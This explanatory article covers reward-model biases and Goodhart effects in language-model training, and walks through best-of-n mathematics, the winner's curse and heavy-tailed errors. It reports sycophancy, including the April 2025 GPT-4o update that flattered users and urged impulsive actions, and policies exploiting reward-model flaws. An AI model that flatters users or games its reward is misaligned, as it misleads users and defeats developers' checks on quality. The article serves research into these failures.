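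Researchers continue to identify traits that reward models may over-reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines exclamation marks, bold text, paragraph breaks and words repeated from the question. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated search for such traits, in which one reward model appeared to give higher scores to redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The search covered only 50 pairs of answers, so its findings need further testing.

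Expressed uncertainty has the opposite effect. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers. All five of their reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A plain correct answer does deserve a higher score than a hedged one if the reward model is right about the facts. But a reward model that often scores a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one trains a policy to sound certain, much as ratings from the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues would have.

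Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, and on how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models. The style effect was weak on average, but for individual language models it could account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers ranked.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when a correction would serve them better. It's harder to measure than length because agreement is often right. For example, an assistant should agree with a user who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

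Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

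Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreement even when the user is wrong in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

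| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In every dataset the most common result was a tie. These figures weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery. They also show how a reward model could learn sycophancy from raters who mostly judge well. If users are usually right, agreement usually accompanies a good answer, and the model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training reward models on the data.

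Direct tests of reward models find sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the persuasive answer, because it was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples and the correction gave no explanation. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic answer usually lost, but it won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

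Newer reward models do better, though not reliably. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Not all of this is deference, since even a correct suggestion cut the oldest model's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The extra text seems to have disrupted its scoring generally. A model from the Allen Institute for AI shows deference more clearly. It favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when that answer was right and 58% when it was wrong.

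Optimising against a biased reward model doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select answers, some kinds of sycophancy fell. But during reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They showed mathematically that light optimisation increases agreement on a prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and reduces it if they score lower. To see how common each case is, they took a set of questions in which the user was wrong and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.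 As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

Reward models can reward sycophancy even when an AI judge replaces human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports on a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI judge that followed Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight.

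Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how a judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. They asked a language model to write scoring guidelines for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guidelines for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model for 1,000 steps on 20 such values, and again with guidelines that favoured the opposite of each value. Policies trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. After 10 steps, the gap was only 0.3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

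### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes more worrying behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

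OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to how memory is used. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

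A made-up example shows how a new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer comes out behind:

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$$

If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the flattering answer comes out ahead:

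$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = +0.2$$

Training would then push the policy towards flattery, even though the primary signal still penalises it as much as before.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that thumbs ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings by independent labellers, because thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and a user who holds a mistaken belief is likely to favour answers that share it. The Bhattacharjee data gives this conjecture mixed support. Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, but its overall gap is smaller than HH-RLHF's.

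Memory could also have contributed without affecting the rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had not stopped the update. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, and their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use suggested that they liked it.

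The A/B test could hardly have caught this problem, because it partly measured how often the model got a thumbs-up, which training had just rewarded. If users give flattering answers high ratings, sycophancy improves the test result. Such ratings also record users' immediate reactions, not whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

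Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The company released it because the evaluations and users' reactions were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

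The case is good evidence that a test that shares the reward's bias can't be an independent check. It's weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also didn't say whether it had trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings or used them in some other way. If OpenAI is right about its primary reward signal, rewards had also been limiting sycophancy before the update.

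### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, though the habit didn't seem alarming at that stage.

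It became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time the company found that the creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Its instructions were to use language playfully, which partly explains the difference.

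To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

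OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they also rose in answers without those instructions, from a lower starting level but by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

Reinforcement learning could have spread it directly. The same network produces answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in the other. Reused training data could also have spread it, because developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. If some of those answers contain goblins, the next model learns to imitate them, even if the reward no longer favours goblins. Its own answers may then enter the data for a later round.

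OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had after the personality was gone. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. The habit's persistence fits the reused-data explanation, but OpenAI reports no experiment measuring how much each route contributed.

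The goblin case offers more direct evidence about rewards than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same tasks. It still doesn't establish that the scorer misjudged any particular answer. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness, so the word could have spread because it often appeared in answers that deserved their high scores. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the creature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and length, would show whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI also refers only to a "reward signal", which could be a trained reward model or a language model following written guidelines, so we can't tell from this case which kind of scorer is more prone to such habits.

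## Why does choosing the highest-scoring answer select for the scorer's mistakes?

Length bias and sycophancy are errors in a consistent direction. But choosing the highest-scoring answer causes trouble even if a reward model's errors are random and it overrates answers as often as it underrates them. We can write the score of any answer as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

where a positive error means that the reward model overrates the answer. An answer can come top of a batch because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or through a mixture of the two. Overrated answers are therefore more common among winners than in the batch as a whole, and a winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality.

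In an example from Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" thousands of times, and a small proxy reward model picked the answer it scored highest from batches of different sizes. The gold score, from a larger reward model, stands in for true quality.

| Answers sampled | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
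| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer won among 10 samples, but lost once the batch was large enough to include wrong answers that the proxy overrated. The gold model also made a mistake when it scored the pothole above the sponge. This is only one riddle, and the gold scores follow a much smoother curve when averaged over many questions.

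### The winner's curse

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several oil companies bid for a drilling lease that would be worth the same to any of them. Each estimates the value, and the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner often overpays. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence, in which students bid for a jar worth 8 dollars and the winning bid averaged 10.01 dollars. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. More bidders make it more likely that at least one is far too optimistic.

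*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-$n$ sampling to an auction. Each extra candidate answer is like an extra bidder, and raises the chance of picking one whose score is much too high.

The curse can also occur without competition. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, all the options are equally good, and the estimates have independent bell-curve errors that average zero. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of ten is too high by 1.54.

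Equal options are an extreme case, because the choice depends entirely on luck. When the options differ, the best one wins more often and the overstatement shrinks, but it can remain large. If three options are one standard deviation apart in true value, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a simulation error.

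The result holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's error averages zero. The winner's average error is therefore at least zero.

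Errors that all the candidates share do less damage. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the decision-maker has a 75% chance of choosing an overrated option, because only one estimate needs to be too high. If both estimates always err together, the chance is 50%, and the winning estimate is right on average. Wahi (2026) similarly points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a constant error can't make best-of-$n$ choose worse answers. The harm comes from errors that differ between answers to the same prompt.

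A reward model also differs from the decision-maker in these examples because her estimates would vary if she repeated them, while a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Rescoring an answer and averaging the results therefore wouldn't remove the error. The randomness comes from which answers the policy produces.

### How much of a winning score is quality?

Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so the winner's expected quality and expected error are each half of this, or 1.25.

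| Answers sampled, $n$ | Average winning score | Winner's average quality | Average quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality rises all the way down the table, so sampling more answers still helps. But the score also overstates quality by a growing amount, from 1.25 points at $n = 16$ to 1.77 at $n = 100$. As the last column shows, the scorer's errors mean that it takes 100 samples to get an answer as good as a perfect scorer would find among 16.

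The gains also slow down quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve averages no more than $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Doubling the average winning score from its value at $n = 16$ takes about 3,000 samples.

When the variances differ, quality and error no longer contribute equally. Let quality $q$ have variance $V_q$ and error $e$ have variance $V_e$, both with mean 0, and let $s = q + e$ be the score. We want the average quality of answers with a given score. Take some multiple $ks$ of the score as a prediction of quality, and choose $k$ so that what remains, $q - ks$, has no correlation with the score:

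$$\mathrm{Cov}(q - ks,\, s) = V_q - k(V_q + V_e) = 0$$

This gives $k = V_q/(V_q + V_e)$. For bell curves like these, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}\, s$$

Given the winner's score, the losing scores add no information about its quality, so the formula applies to winners as well. Quality makes up 80% of a winning score if the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, and 20% if they have four times the variance. The next table keeps $n$ at 16 and the variance of quality at 1. Its second column shows how often the scorer would pick the better of two random answers.

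| Error variance | Pairs ranked correctly | Average winning score | Winner's average quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The least accurate scorer selects the worst answers and gives them the highest scores, so a high score after selection is poor evidence that selection worked. We can't place a real reward model in this table from its test accuracy alone, because accuracy tests usually measure agreement with human labels, not with true quality.

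Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and call this effect "regressional Goodhart" because it is a form of regression to the mean. Under the formula, quality lags behind the score but never falls as the score rises.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the first example, that means halving every score. The winner's halved score then matches its quality on average, but the same answer still ranks first, so the choice is no better.

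Discounting scores for their expected error can improve the choice if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the reward model judges 90% of a policy's answers fairly well, with an error variance of 0.25, and the other 10% badly, with an error variance of 4, perhaps because their style was rare in the training data. Quality has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Scores in the unreliable group are much more spread out, so this group supplies about 73% of the answers that score above 3. At a score of exactly 3, an answer from the reliable group has an expected quality of 2.4, and one from the unreliable group 0.6. Choosing by score therefore favours the kinds of answers that the reward model is worst at judging, even if it doesn't overrate them on average.

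Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of the bell-curve model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tried them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The score is accuracy on the small set, and accuracy on 600 other questions stands in for true quality. Adding questions to the small set makes the score more precise, so the researchers could control the size of its errors.

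| Questions used for selection | Overstatement of the gain, predicted | Overstatement of the gain, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

These figures are averages over 72 changes that the models accepted in the first round. The predictions for individual tasks and models were sometimes wrong by several points, so the experiment supports the formula only as a rough guide. After the first round, the loops reused the same questions, so the formula no longer applied exactly. The overstatement also built up, and by the end of the loops, scores on a 16-question set exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a 256-question set.

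### Where the winners come from

The bell-curve example assumes a particular pattern of errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Khalaf and colleagues to describe best-of-$n$ exactly for any pattern of errors.

For a given prompt, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a particular answer, so an answer at $u = 0.99$ scores higher than 99% of them. If ties are rare, a randomly sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the answers at position $u$.

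Now draw $n$ answers. An answer at position $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ answers could be the winner, so the winner's position has probability density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging quality over the winner's possible positions gives

$$\text{expected quality} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

When $n$ is 1, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ equals 1 everywhere, and the integral is the policy's average quality. As $n$ grows, more of the weight falls on the highest-scoring answers. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% by score is $1 - 0.99^n$.

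| Answers sampled, $n$ | Winner from the top 10% | Winner from the top 1% | Winner from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The formula uses the scores only to rank the answers. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, changing the scores to 1, 2 and 300 doesn't affect which one wins. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the scores. Under the penalised objective in the first section, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 1 point multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7, and a lead of 10 points by about 22,000. A badly overrated answer can therefore get far more probability than a slightly overrated one.

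Because best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, the selected answer's win rate by the reward model's own scores is almost meaningless as a measure of quality. If we draw $n$ answers, pick the highest-scoring one and compare it with one fresh answer, the fresh answer scores highest only once in $n+1$ tries. Apart from ties, the selected answer therefore wins $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $n = 16$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is the highest possible win rate, and that the actual rate is close to it when no single answer is likely. A scorer that gave every answer a random number would achieve the same rate by its own scores, although its choices would be no better than chance.

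The formula also explains why average accuracy on pairs of answers can miss the errors that matter. Suppose a flaw in the scorer fills the top 1% of its ranking with bad answers. Only about 2% of random test pairs would include one of these answers, so the flaw could lower measured accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Yet best-of-$n$ would return one of them 47% of the time with $n = 64$, compared with 4% with $n = 4$. A flaw can therefore go unnoticed at a small $n$ and become serious when a developer samples more answers.

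This argument shows that ranking accuracy could mislead, but not that it usually does. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task and found that ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the top scores at identifying cases where a smaller $n$ would give better answers. Only nine of the 130 cases were of this kind, eight of them in programming. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy reached 0.972 and the other measure 0.983, a difference that could be due to chance. Reward models that rank the top-scoring answers badly often rank other answers badly too, so low average accuracy can still be a warning sign.

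Researchers can measure quality at many values of $n$ without drawing new batches each time. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* describes how to reuse one pool of scored answers by considering every possible batch of size $n$ within it. With a pool of four answers and $n = 2$, there are six possible pairs. The highest-scoring answer wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one, and the last wins none. The expected quality of best-of-2 is therefore

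$$\frac{3 q_1 + 2 q_2 + q_3}{6}$$

where $q_1$ is the quality of the top-scoring answer, and so on. The method can't say what happens when $n$ is larger than the pool. A pool of 32 answers will usually contain none from the policy's top 0.1%, which supplies most of the winners at $n = 1,000$.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-$n$ changes which answers users see, and the winner's density $n u^{n-1}$ gives the KL divergence from the reference policy in a few lines. A single random answer has density 1 at every position, so the ratio of new to old probability at position $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among the winners:

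$$\mathrm{KL} = E[\ln(n u^{n-1})] = \ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u]$$

For winners, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, which leaves the formula from the first section:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Going from $n = 1,000$ to $n = 60,000$ raises the result from 5.9 nats to 10.0. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats. OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning had typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall. Matching that with best-of-$n$ would require sampling about 60,000 answers per question.

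Best-of-$n$ also can't return an answer that the policy didn't sample. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, a batch of 16 has a 0.16% chance of containing one, while a batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning can make the same exploit common because, as Wahi notes, once the policy has sampled it and received a high reward, training makes it more probable in later answers.

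Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that ties are rare, which fails when the policy is likely to give the same answer more than once. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers, each with a 50% chance, and the reward model prefers the first. Best-of-$n$ returns the second only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. At $n = 16$ the selected answer is almost always the first, and the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, compared with 1.8 from the formula. Increasing $n$ further hardly changes which answer is selected, so the true divergence stays at 0.69 while the formula's value keeps growing.

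Short factual questions come close to this case. When Beirami and colleagues asked a language model "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value at about 20 samples. For long answers it's usually accurate, because a model rarely writes the same long text twice. As a rule of thumb, the formula works when $n$ times the probability of the winning answer is much less than 1, and can be far too high when that product is much greater than 1. Because the formula never underestimates how far best-of-$n$ moves from the reference policy, plotting quality against it can make the method look less efficient than it is when researchers compare it with reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

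## When does harder optimisation make answers worse?

When a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, high scores overstate quality, but average quality still rises with the score. A single rare flaw in the reward model can reverse this. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a policy's answers triggers such a flaw and gets the top score, although its quality is −2, lower than about 98% of ordinary answers. The other answers follow the earlier bell-curve example, in which quality and error each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

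Best-of-$n$ returns a flawed answer whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. If $q_n$ is the winner's average quality without the flaw, then with the flaw it is

$$0.999^n\, q_n - 2\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

| Answers sampled, $n$ | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality without the flaw | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
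| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 300 | 26% | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.60 | −1.97 |

Quality peaks at about 1.43 with around 70 samples. With about 750, the selected answer is on average no better than a random one. A developer who tried values of $n$ up to 64 would see only improvement. Accuracy tests on random pairs would barely detect the flaw either.

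### Light and heavy tails

The flaw in this example produces rare but enormous errors. Gui and colleagues worked out more generally when such errors matter. They assume that the score is quality plus error, that quality has a maximum and a minimum, and that the error is independent of quality. The result at large $n$ then depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

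Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. An answer that scores 10 is either a good one that the reward model overrates by 9 or a bad one that it overrates by 10. The high score is strong evidence of quality only if an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three kinds of error.

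| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under a bell curve with variance 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, here 2.7, so a very high score is no better evidence of a good answer than a fairly high one. With heavy-tailed errors, the factor shrinks towards 1 as errors grow. An error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is good or bad.

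Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ follows this pattern. As $n$ grows, quality rises very slowly to its maximum with bell-curve errors, and levels off between the average and the maximum with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the policy's average, erasing the gain from selection. In the heavy-tailed example from the table, the best $n$ is only 11.

Even if only a small proportion of errors are heavy-tailed and the rest follow a bell curve, quality eventually falls back to the average as $n$ grows. A smaller proportion only delays the decline, so tests at small $n$ can't show that a larger $n$ is safe.

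*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the reward model's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, then among the top-scoring answers, higher scores go with lower quality. Heavy-tailed errors can also undermine the KL penalty that developers use in reinforcement learning.

Errors that are independent of quality can bring the winner's average quality back down to that of all answers, but they can't keep it below that level at very large $n$. In the opening example, the winner's quality ends near −2 because only bad answers have the flaw. If the flawed answers had an average quality of 0 instead, the winner's average quality would be 0.84 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.02 at $n = 5{,}000$.

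Selection can also be worse than random just because the reward model's errors are larger for bad answers. This could happen if, for example, the model was trained on few incoherent answers and scores them erratically. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and good answers have quality 1 while bad answers have quality −1. The reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.5 for good answers and 2 for bad ones.

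To score 3, a good answer needs an error of four standard deviations, but a bad answer needs only two. So 87% of the answers that score 1 are good, but only 63% of those that score 2 and 1% of those that score 3. Yet this scorer ranks a good answer above a bad one 83% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that in such cases, quality ends up at the level where the errors vary most. If that level is below the policy's average, best-of-$n$ with a large enough $n$ is worse than picking an answer at random.

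They also ran simulations to see how large $n$ must be for these effects to appear. Quality was equally likely to take any value between −1.73 and 1.73. For each kind of error, they tried six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, with $n$ up to 512.

| Errors | Result up to $n = 512$ |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Quality rose throughout in all six settings |
| Laplace | No clear decline |
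| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Clear decline in all 24 settings |
| Student's t, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom | No clear decline |
| Bell curve, larger errors for bad answers | Clear decline in four of six settings |
| Bell curve, larger errors for good answers | Quality highest at $n = 512$ in all six settings |

In theory, quality eventually returns to the average under any Student's t distribution. With 10 or 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is thin enough that the decline comes after $n = 512$. A more accurate scorer also delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from $n = 12$ to $n = 32$.

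Quality fell most, by 1.94 points, when the scorer's errors were larger for bad answers, and it ended below that of a random answer. In another setting where quality fell, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

The simulations confirm the theory on data built to fit it, but they can't show what kind of tail a real reward model's errors have. Clear declines were rare in the real answer pools that Gui and colleagues tested.

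### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The tails describe only the size of the errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of error, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse, in which choosing by an imperfect score also selects for errors in that score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable because it affects any inexact measure.

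Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose the true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $x - x^2/10$, and the training data contains only answers of 100 to 300 words. Over that range, the straight line $0.3 + 0.6x$ is off by at most 0.1, so a reward model could learn this line and fit the data well.

| Length in words | Score | True quality |
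|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0 |

Training a policy on this score improves answers until they reach 500 words, which is already outside the data, and then makes them worse because the learned rule is too simple. The relation between score and quality can also change abruptly. For example, a reward model that processes only the first 2,000 words of an answer can't penalise nonsense after that.

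*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation (estimating beyond it). The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. In language models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial features that usually accompany quality come to largely determine the scores of unfamiliar answers.

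Causal Goodhart happens when a policy changes something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. That rule may have been accurate for every answer in the data, but it stops working once the policy adds padding. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in experiments, with quality lagging behind the score. But if readers dislike the padding, quality will fall.

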